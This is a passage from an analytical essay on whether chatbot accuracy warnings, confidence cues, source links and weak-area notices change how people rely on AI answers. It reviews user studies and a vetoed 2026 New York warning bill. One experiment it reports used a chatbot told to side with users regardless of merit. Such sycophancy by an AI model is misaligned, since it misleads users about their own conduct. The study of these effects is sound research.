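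*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which people can attempt without succeeding. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision. Someone selling shares might doubt the chatbot's tax rate, look it up, find a page for the wrong year and still use the outdated rate. Someone else might doubt the rate just as much but use it without checking because the return is due that night.

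Blanchard and colleagues compare 18 studies, nearly all of which measured reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. So when a warning fails in an experiment, it is usually unclear whether it didn't make people sceptical or made them sceptical but didn't lead them to verify the answers. The reviewers conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects.

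### What people already believe

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers. The researchers work for Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public-service advertising, and Google probably has an interest in showing that its users are well informed. But other surveys have had similar results. In Saudi Arabia, *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* found that 75% of the students surveyed acknowledged that these models may produce incorrect information.

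Almost no one believes that chatbots never err, so the first premise is more plausible if it means that people underestimate how often chatbots err. "Sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred, and the American survey did not ask for a number. Several respondents wanted one. "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong," one wrote, and another asked which categories were more reliable.

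A general warning cannot correct an underestimate, for the same reason that the Italian notices could not: it gives no rate.

### Noticing and understanding

Older research on mandatory disclosure is mostly discouraging. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures because they cost the state little and offend almost nobody, although people rarely read, understand or use them. Each new notice competes with all the others for attention, even if it looks harmless on its own. Ben-Shahar and Schneider recommend abandoning most mandatory disclosures.

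Disclosure is easiest to criticise in online contracts. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left it too soon to have read much.

This is strong evidence against a warning in the terms of service, but weaker evidence against a line below the message box, which takes two seconds to read and needs no click. The greater danger for a short notice is habituation, where people stop responding to a signal they have seen many times. When Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings, activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time the same warning appeared. Hospitals have a similar problem. In a review of studies of software that alerts doctors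 to unsafe prescriptions, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day will see the same warning more than 3,000 times a year, nearly always under an answer that is right or seems to be. They will probably stop noticing it. There is little direct evidence of this, because most experiments on chatbot warnings last a few minutes and measure the effect while the warning is new. If repetition weakens the effect, these experiments overstate what a permanent warning would do.

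Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position and type size of disclaimers and asked 52 people, most of them highly educated, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Placement made no significant difference. For texts with no disclaimer, people still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.40 for one in bold type. The survey is too small to settle whether placement matters, but it is a good reason not to judge a warning by asking people whether it influenced them.

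Some warnings do work. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. When the browser warned that a website might steal passwords or install harmful software, users turned back about three quarters of the time in Chrome and nine tenths of the time in Firefox. Unlike a chatbot's notice, these warnings fill the screen, appear rarely and concern the page the user is about to open. Yet Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appeared on harmless sites.

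Parents in the United States also responded to warnings about aspirin. In the early 1980s researchers linked aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Health officials publicised the link, and aspirin labels had to carry a warning from 1986. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. News coverage and doctors' advice probably caused most of the decline before the label became compulsory. But these warnings were more specific than "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't identify a risky question or a safer source. They named a drug, an age group and two illnesses, and parents could easily buy a different painkiller.

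People can also read a notice without drawing the intended conclusion. American makers of dietary supplements may claim that a pill "supports joint health" if the label adds that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat any disease. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on these disclaimers and found that they did not reliably convey their meaning to consumers.

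A few of Todkar's respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI system was honest and knew its limits, and trusted it more, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The developer puts the same disclaimer under every answer, so it doesn't indicate how carefully any of them was produced. The respondents' inference makes more sense for human advisers, since those who volunteer that they might be wrong are often more careful than those who don't.

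Kelley and colleagues also had respondents highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "Verify the results" got four. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain how to check an answer. That is sensible, but a preference for friendlier wording is not evidence that the wording works, and a warning might be effective partly because it is unwelcome.

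### From doubt to a changed decision

The most direct test of the fourth premise used ChatGPT's own notice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read a message attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other, and they could then switch. Some students saw a prominent warning alongside the message: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

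The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), which from a starting rate of 15.3% corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32%. The trial is therefore compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the number of switches.

The students also put little trust in the advice, so the warning had little trust to reduce. Researchers measure the weight people give advice on a scale from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they adopt it completely). The average was 0.30 in earlier studies and 0.15 in this one. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that once an adviser's credibility is low enough, further cautions have little effect. If so, the result may not apply to someone with a tax question who trusts the chatbot much more. Because the researchers deliberately made each case fit both diagnoses, the trial could measure whether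 students followed the advice but not whether they were right to do so.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same wording on the general public in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read an article, which for most of them was a one-sided defence of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everybody. They then rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

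The article shifted people's views whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. Adding ChatGPT's disclaimer did not significantly affect their trust in AI or their agreement with the article. The agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI output can be biased or false. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but the article's claims influenced them just as much.

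In a second experiment, with 620 people, a longer explanation again reduced trust. It may also have weakened the article's influence slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A 77-word correction, which identified the article's evidence as largely incorrect and described the main criticisms of the theory, did reduce its influence. The researchers could not distinguish the views of people who got both the explanation and the correction from those of people who had never read the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warned readers knew too little economics to find the flaws themselves. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes but doesn't know the tax rate would have the same difficulty spotting a wrong one.

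A larger experiment found a similar gap between what people think of a chatbot and what they do with its advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no banner, and others saw an identity notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on anything. The remaining groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these groups also saw a sentence about harm to relationships.

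Both explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither made people significantly less sure that they had been in the right or significantly more willing to apologise. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter, and their results do not quite rule out a benefit of that size in how right people felt. Flattery is also a different problem from a wrong tax rate, because people want to believe that they behaved well but have no similar attachment to a tax rate.

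None of these experiments tested whether a warning makes people look something up. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. That seems to conflict with a figure the FTC attributes to Anthropic, that more than 90% of the time consumers accept AI output without checking it. Both could be true, because someone who checks one answer in twenty does check some of the time, but people probably also overstate how often they check.

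For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six hard factual questions, showed them a chatbot's answer to each, and used a browser extension to log the websites they visited. The chatbot was right about half the time. Of the participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether an answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. Checking depended on the person, above all on how much they trusted chatbots in general.

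The people who always checked did not need a warning. A mandate would have to change the behavior of the 63 who never did, but the experiment included no warning, so it cannot show whether one would have led them to check. Checking is also not always enough. Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, probably because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results conflict.

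People may also check an answer in the wrong place. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people used them in a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Some of those who relied on the chatbot most hesitated over a false answer, but they asked the same chatbot follow-up questions and then accepted what it had told them. A warning to "check important info" would not have stopped them, because they could reasonably have thought they were checking.

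Defenders of compulsory warnings can reasonably argue that the experiments are too small to detect effects that matter to a government. Suppose again that a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong medicine doses a year. If a warning leads one parent in a hundred to read the leaflet, it spares 100 children a wrong dose, but a trial with a few hundred participants would not detect that effect. Even an effect this small would seem worthwhile, since the warning costs almost nothing to display. However, this argument counts only the wrong answers that people reject because of a warning and leaves out the right answers they also reject.

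### Fewer answers accepted, or fewer wrong ones?

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and users accept 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. They accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If a general warning makes them more cautious about every answer, and they accept only 80% of each kind, they accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. They avoid one mistake but also reject nine more right answers.

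With general warnings, overreliance, or acting on wrong answers, has fallen. But users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so appropriate reliance, which means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones, has not improved. A study that counted only the wrong answers people accepted would make the warnings look effective.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people do with the answers they reject. If they check all ten successfully, at a minute each, they spend ten minutes to catch one error. That is time well spent if the error was an overdose for a child, but not if it was a film's release date. If they give up instead, they lose nine useful answers.

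The tradeoff also gets worse as chatbots improve. Among the four chatbots Forum AI tested, the worst had an error rate of 43% and the best had a rate of 9%. With this kind of blanket caution, users would lose 1.3 right answers for each wrong one they avoid with the worst chatbot, and ten with the best.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether real warnings work this way. The study recruited 400 people for two tasks, answering hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. Participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad. One group got plain advice. A second got the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information because the model might not know their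 full context. A third got advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth got an argument from which they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only the cases in which the advice conflicted with the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed when wrong | Followed when right |
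|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 52% |
| Indirect answer | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and indirect answers had roughly the effects the worked example predicts. People followed less bad advice and apparently less good advice too, although the drop in following good advice was not statistically significant. This trade-off looks tolerable here because the advice was wrong half the time. If it were wrong one time in ten, then in every 100 disagreements highlighting would prevent about two mistakes but lead people to miss nearly thirteen right answers.

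People who saw the disclaimer followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and it was the only version that significantly improved the ratio between the two, from 1.17 to 1.62. Blanchard and colleagues write in their summary that such measures generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. That is fair, but it omits that the disclaimer, the plainest and cheapest of the three, was an exception.

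Building a law on this exception would be unwise. The researchers made many comparisons, and this one, which rests on two logic questions, was only just significant (p = 0.04). With the jars, the disclaimer produced no significant improvement. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people followed 53% of bad advice with the disclaimer and 61% without it, but they also followed less of the good advice (74% instead of 80%). None of the versions significantly raised the share of correct final answers to the logic questions. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect with long use.

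*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the fifth premise. In the study, 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers, of which six were true, six had subtle fabrications and six had glaring ones. Half the participants saw a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. They rated the false answers lower than participants who saw no warning did, but did not rate the true ones significantly lower.

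So a general warning can make people more discerning. But the effect was small, and the study's conditions favoured it. The participants' task was to judge accuracy, which people using a chatbot to get something done are mostly not thinking about. Two thirds of the answers were false, and some of the fabrications were hard to miss, such as one that changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green". Warned participants clicked "dislike" more often, but they were about as willing as the others to like or share the answers.

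These results may differ because a warning makes people look harder at an answer, which helps only if the error is visible. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A neon green object looks wrong, and a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument in a logic question. But a photograph doesn't show how many chickpeas are hidden in the middle of the jar, and an outdated tax rate looks just like a current one. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who described their habits said they check results that look suspicious or contradict what they already know. If this explanation is right, general warnings help least with errors in tax rates, refund periods and medicine doses, which are the kind that cost consumers money or injure them.

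### Choosing a service

A defender of compulsory warnings could also reply by dropping the fourth and fifth premises as stated, and argue that a warning may help people decide whether to use a chatbot at all, or for what, even if it doesn't change how they treat a particular answer. Someone who has read that answers can be wrong may ask a chatbot to draft letters but ask a pharmacist about doses. The Italian authority's cases rested on the decision to use the service, so experiments on single answers do not refute its reasoning.

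The experiments give this reply some support. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who saw the explicit banners said they were less likely to return to the chatbot for similar questions. The 174-word explanation that Spearing and colleagues used lowered general trust in AI, which presumably affects where people take their questions. But these results are stated intentions and attitudes, not behavior, and they depended heavily on the wording. The identity notice did not affect people's intention to return, and ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer did not lower trust.

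If the purpose is to help people make an informed choice, the usual notice is too short and in the wrong place. A fuller explanation on the sign-up page, with examples of the questions a chatbot tends to get wrong, would reach people while they are still deciding whether to sign up, and they would not see it often enough to start ignoring it. Kelley and colleagues likewise think that new users may need more reminders than regular users, who already know that mistakes happen.

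Even a good explanation of this sort could only help people choose between a chatbot and an alternative, not between two chatbots that both display it. Whether the alternative is better depends on the question. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots for medical questions did no better than people who used whatever source they liked, so a warning that put them off chatbots would probably not have made their answers less accurate. But when NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by foreign governments, the chatbots did better, so a warning that sent people back to search engines would have left them more exposed to those stories.

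## Do confidence scores, sources and specific cues work better?

A general warning doesn't help people find the one outdated tax rate among many correct answers. A cue attached to an individual answer could help if it reflects how accurate that answer is and people act on it. Most experiments have tested only whether people act on such cues.

### Where the cues come from

A developer can calculate a confidence score from the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as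 the score. A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, but Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that this is less accurate.

The developer can show the score as a percentage, reduce it to "high" or "low", or have the chatbot begin a doubtful answer with "I'm not sure, but". In each case users have to decide how much doubt is too much and then find a better source themselves. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting, which applies the same probabilities to single words and so also shows users which part to check.

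To provide source links, the software usually searches for web pages, the model writes an answer from them, and the software attaches the links. Checking these links takes more work from the user, who has to open the page, find the passage, and judge whether it is current and supports the answer.

To warn users about a known weak area, the developer tests the chatbot on many kinds of question, finds the kinds it often gets wrong, and displays a notice whenever somebody asks one of them. Users don't have to interpret a probability, but they still need a more reliable source to consult.

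### Six versions of a screenshot

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, at the time of the research. In June 2025 the team showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a badly wrong one. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

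Each screenshot had one of six displays:

- no cue at all
- a label for high or low confidence, with a "Learn more" link
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The average rating was 3.77 among those who saw a high-confidence cue and 3.62 among those who saw a low-confidence cue, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the second group leaned towards thinking the answer accurate. People also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63), so they badly needed help telling them apart, but the cues had little effect on their ratings.

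After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no display differed significantly from any other in perceived accuracy. This result is less informative than it seems because the comparison pools the high and low versions of each confidence cue, which affect perceived accuracy in opposite directions.

There are two better reasons not to read too much into the small effect. First, Warren and colleagues asked people to rate a picture. Participants did not have to act on an answer and could not open the sources, so the experiment cannot show whether a low score leads people to check. Second, the researchers gave high and low cues to right and wrong answers alike, so they could measure whether people respond to a cue but not whether an accurate cue would help them.

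The cues may also have had little effect because people do not agree on what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation partway through. Someone who reads 85% as "already checked" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error. A score therefore needs an explanation beside it, such as "about 15 in 100 answers with this score are wrong".

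### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured people's behavior by giving 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers based on what Microsoft's Copilot produced in July 2023, so the system is now very old. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

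People who saw first-person phrases expressing uncertainty agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no such phrases, and gave more correct final answers (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw the first-person phrases reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

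However, the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7% correct) and unhedged ones (73.6%). Apparently the phrases made them more careful about the whole system, as a general warning is supposed to do. That kind of caution helps when half the answers are wrong. People who never saw the system did at least as well as any other group, with 74.2% correct.

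The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come closer to testing a hedge that tracks accuracy. In them, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

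The researchers measured two gaps between the models' internal confidence and people's confidence in the models' answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, quoted by UC Irvine (2025), describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". Both gaps narrowed when the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's internal confidence.

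So the models had useful information about their own errors that their ordinary prose did not convey. This is the best evidence for confidence cues, but participants estimated probabilities and had no decision of their own at stake. The researchers also picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In ordinary use, doubtful answers are rarer, and people may pay less attention to the hedges.

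Small differences in wording can considerably change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few people could explain the difference between being pretty sure and being pretty confident. If a law only told developers to express uncertainty, they could choose phrases that had little effect on reliance. They would have a commercial reason to do so, because the first-person hedges in the 2024 experiment also made people less inclined to use the system.

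### Links that most people do not open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and source links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers in 2024 with GPT-4o and the search tool Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. The table shows the share of people who agreed with each kind of answer.

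| Version of the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With source links | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

(The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why the bare wrong answers were more convincing than the right ones.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which appropriate reliance requires and most other cues fail to achieve. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the realistic comparison is between explanations with and without links. In that comparison, links reduced agreement with wrong answers only from 83% to 77%.

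One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

The conditions were also favourable, because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with references even if the references were invented or irrelevant, and lost that trust once they checked. If most people never check, a bad link mainly makes a wrong answer seem more trustworthy.

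More detailed evidence does not necessarily solve this. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that splits an AI answer into separate claims and shows which ones the source documents support. When 26 researchers used it to edit AI-written text, they trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations but relied on its text just as much. Checking was hard work and they had limited time, and a consumer finishing a tax return faces the same constraints.

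People responded better to a flaw they could see without opening anything. In the 2025 experiment, one answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When the explanation contradicted itself like this, people agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the chatbot's explanations had such contradictions, so the estimate is rough. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies, which developers could use software to find. But this would usually miss an error such as an outdated tax rate, which tends to be consistent with the rest of the answer.

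### Telling users where a system tends to fail

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notices about an AI system's weak areas, though not with chatbots. They had 225 people spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds, with 30 items each. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help, but for ten of the items they also saw the system's accuracy on that type of item, which was much lower than 90%.

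The notices could significantly improve the accuracy of people working with the system, because people corrected more of its mistakes on items with a notice and relied on it more for items without one. Their general trust in the system did not change significantly. The benefit varied between tasks, depending on whether the failures were already obvious and whether people could do better themselves. For example, a warning that the system can't tell two birds apart is of little use to someone who can't distinguish them either.

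A chatbot's users are often in that position, but unlike the participants, they can usually look the answer up. A useful notice would therefore name a better source: "This chatbot often gives out-of-date tax rates. Check the rate on the tax authority's website." That would be about as specific as the aspirin warnings. DeepSeek's promised line under medical, legal and financial answers is less specific because it would appear whether or not the chatbot is bad at those topics. A user who asks many health questions would see it constantly and probably learn to ignore it.

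Cabrera and colleagues recommend notices that are short, tell people what to do, and cover only failures that are common or serious. They explain that developers may not simply fix a failure because retraining the model can cause others, and the necessary data may be expensive or hard to get. These are fair reasons to use an interim notice when a problem is hard to fix, but they don't justify leaving an old tax rate in place.

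### What a law could require

A law could require a source that the user can check. To be useful, it would have to require that the linked page exists and supports the particular claim, which a regulator could test on a sample of answers. The law could also require the chatbot to display the supporting passage and its date beside the answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked excerpts because they reduced the work of checking, and the 189 people who never opened a link might have read an excerpt. The date would matter most for the seller of shares. A passage from before October 2024 could support the old capital gains rate, but its date would give the seller a reason to doubt that the rate still applied.

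A law could instead require a confidence score. One objection is that an inaccurate score is worse than none, because people will stop checking the answers it rates as reliable.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. With no cue, users check 200 answers at random and find 20 errors. The developer then marks 150 answers as doubtful, and users check only those. If the marked answers include 60 of the wrong ones, users find three times as many errors with fewer checks. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, users find only about 15 errors and become more confident in the 85 wrong answers they missed.

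The objection is right about untested scores. People respond only weakly to cues, which limits both the harm and the benefit. Users also cannot easily tell when a score is bad. When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was wrong, people lost more trust in the chatbot if it had displayed high confidence, so developers have some reason to be careful. But those people learned of the error within minutes, whereas someone who has used the wrong tax rate may not find out until the tax authority writes to them.

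A regulator would therefore have to approve the score as well as its display. The score would have to be well calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones in each subject, since Ravikumar found that calibration varies between subjects. The test is manageable. If a developer claims that answers with a given score are right 90% of the time, a regulator can check 1,000 of them to measure the true share to within about two percentage points.

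Some errors would still go unflagged. A model may give the old tax rate a high probability, and the score would then reassure the user about a wrong answer. A developer could protect itself by marking far more answers as doubtful, and Warren and colleagues think cautious scores may be preferable. But if the chatbot marks nearly every answer as doubtful, the cue becomes no more specific than a general warning.

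Voluntary scores need some control too. In the United States, the substantiation rule probably already applies to a percentage displayed beside an answer.

A notice about the chatbot's known weak areas doesn't require users to interpret a probability, and it seems the most promising of these requirements for questions about tax rates or medicine doses. A regulator could read the developer's test results, ask the chatbot the same kinds of question and check whether the notice appears. But the experimental support comes from 225 people classifying reviews and pictures, so researchers should test the notice on chatbot users before a legislature makes it compulsory.

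Putting notices on some answers can also falsely reassure people about the rest. Cabrera's participants relied more on the system where they saw no notice, which helps only if the system is reliable there. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. If a developer had tested its chatbot on tax but not on pensions, adding a notice to the tax answers might therefore make the pension answers more persuasive.

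A duty to disclose *known* weaknesses would also give developers a reason not to look for them. The law would have to make developers test the subjects on which errors harm consumers most, and treat a fault as known once an outside body such as Which? or Full Fact had reported it to them. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, advise regulators against blanket requirements on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research. Microsoft would benefit from this, but the advice fits the study's results, in which "I'm not sure" had a significant effect and "It's not clear" did not. A law could require each developer to show in a trial with users that its cue leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, and leave the wording to the developer.

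## May a government compel a warning?

A law that requires a notice makes a company publish words it might not have chosen. This raises a free-speech problem in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. The problem arose in New York in 2026, when the legislature passed a bill requiring AI systems to carry a general warning and the governor refused to sign it.

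### A one-line notice in New York

The bill began with a chatbot's false claims about state legislators. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that when reporters typed the names of more than a dozen legislators into Meta's chatbot with the words "sexual harassment", it invented a scandal for most of them, including an investigation and the loss of committee posts. It did this to Kristen Gonzalez and Clyde Vanel, who chaired the Senate and Assembly panels on internet and technology.

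Meta replied that its features already told users that AI "might return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". This general warning had not stopped the chatbot from spreading the stories, but Vanel and Gonzalez still proposed making such a warning compulsory.

The first version, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10103B* (2024), covered only systems designed for consumers and set a yearly penalty of $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less. Later drafts were not limited to consumer systems, and New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 3411-A* (2025) raised the penalty to as much as $1,000 for each user who got no warning, with no cap on the total. The final text, New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 3411-B* (2025), kept that penalty and required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display" a notice that its outputs may be inaccurate.

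A company that left the notice off a chatbot with a million users in New York would have owed at most $100,000 a year under the bill's first version, and up to $1 billion under the final one. A court could have imposed far less, but the bill did not tie the penalty to any harm.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. Trade groups then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. In a letter of 11 August, the American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology firms, objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice" that treated general chatbots the same as tools built and tested for one task. It also asked when a telephone voice system, which has no screen, should give the notice. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, complained in its memo *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*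 that the bill covered chatbots used only by a company's own staff, as well as image generators, to which the idea of accuracy often doesn't apply.

The letter from CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, was less careful, because it objected to two phrases the legislature had already deleted. One was the word "inappropriate". The other was a duty to "consistently apprise" users, which CCIA feared could mean a spoken warning before every answer. CCIA was right, though, that the bill didn't define "conspicuously". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* points out that the state's law on algorithmic pricing, passed a year earlier, did define it.

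Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but thought this bill too broad. It would have applied to artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual, and so might have violated federal free-speech protections. She called its approach "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all", the fintech group's phrase. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her on the bill.

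Vanel answered that he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different platforms. That is a fair description, since the bill left the size, place and exact words of the notice to each company, but the trade groups called the same freedom vagueness. The sponsors could also point out that ChatGPT already displays such a notice, while Grok's warning is in its terms of service and not on the screen where people type. A law would have required almost no change from ChatGPT's maker, and Grok's maker would have had to move a sentence. Vanel hopes for a compromise in 2027. The governor's stated objection leaves room for one because it concerns the bill's breadth, not a notice on a chatbot that answers tax questions.

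### When the state may make a company state a fact

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests that American courts apply to laws that compel speech. The choice of test often decides the case.

- *Strict scrutiny* is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
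- *Intermediate scrutiny*, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review applies to some compelled disclosures in commerce. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", it must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws that get this test survive it.

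The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it gives consumers valuable information, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a relevant fact.

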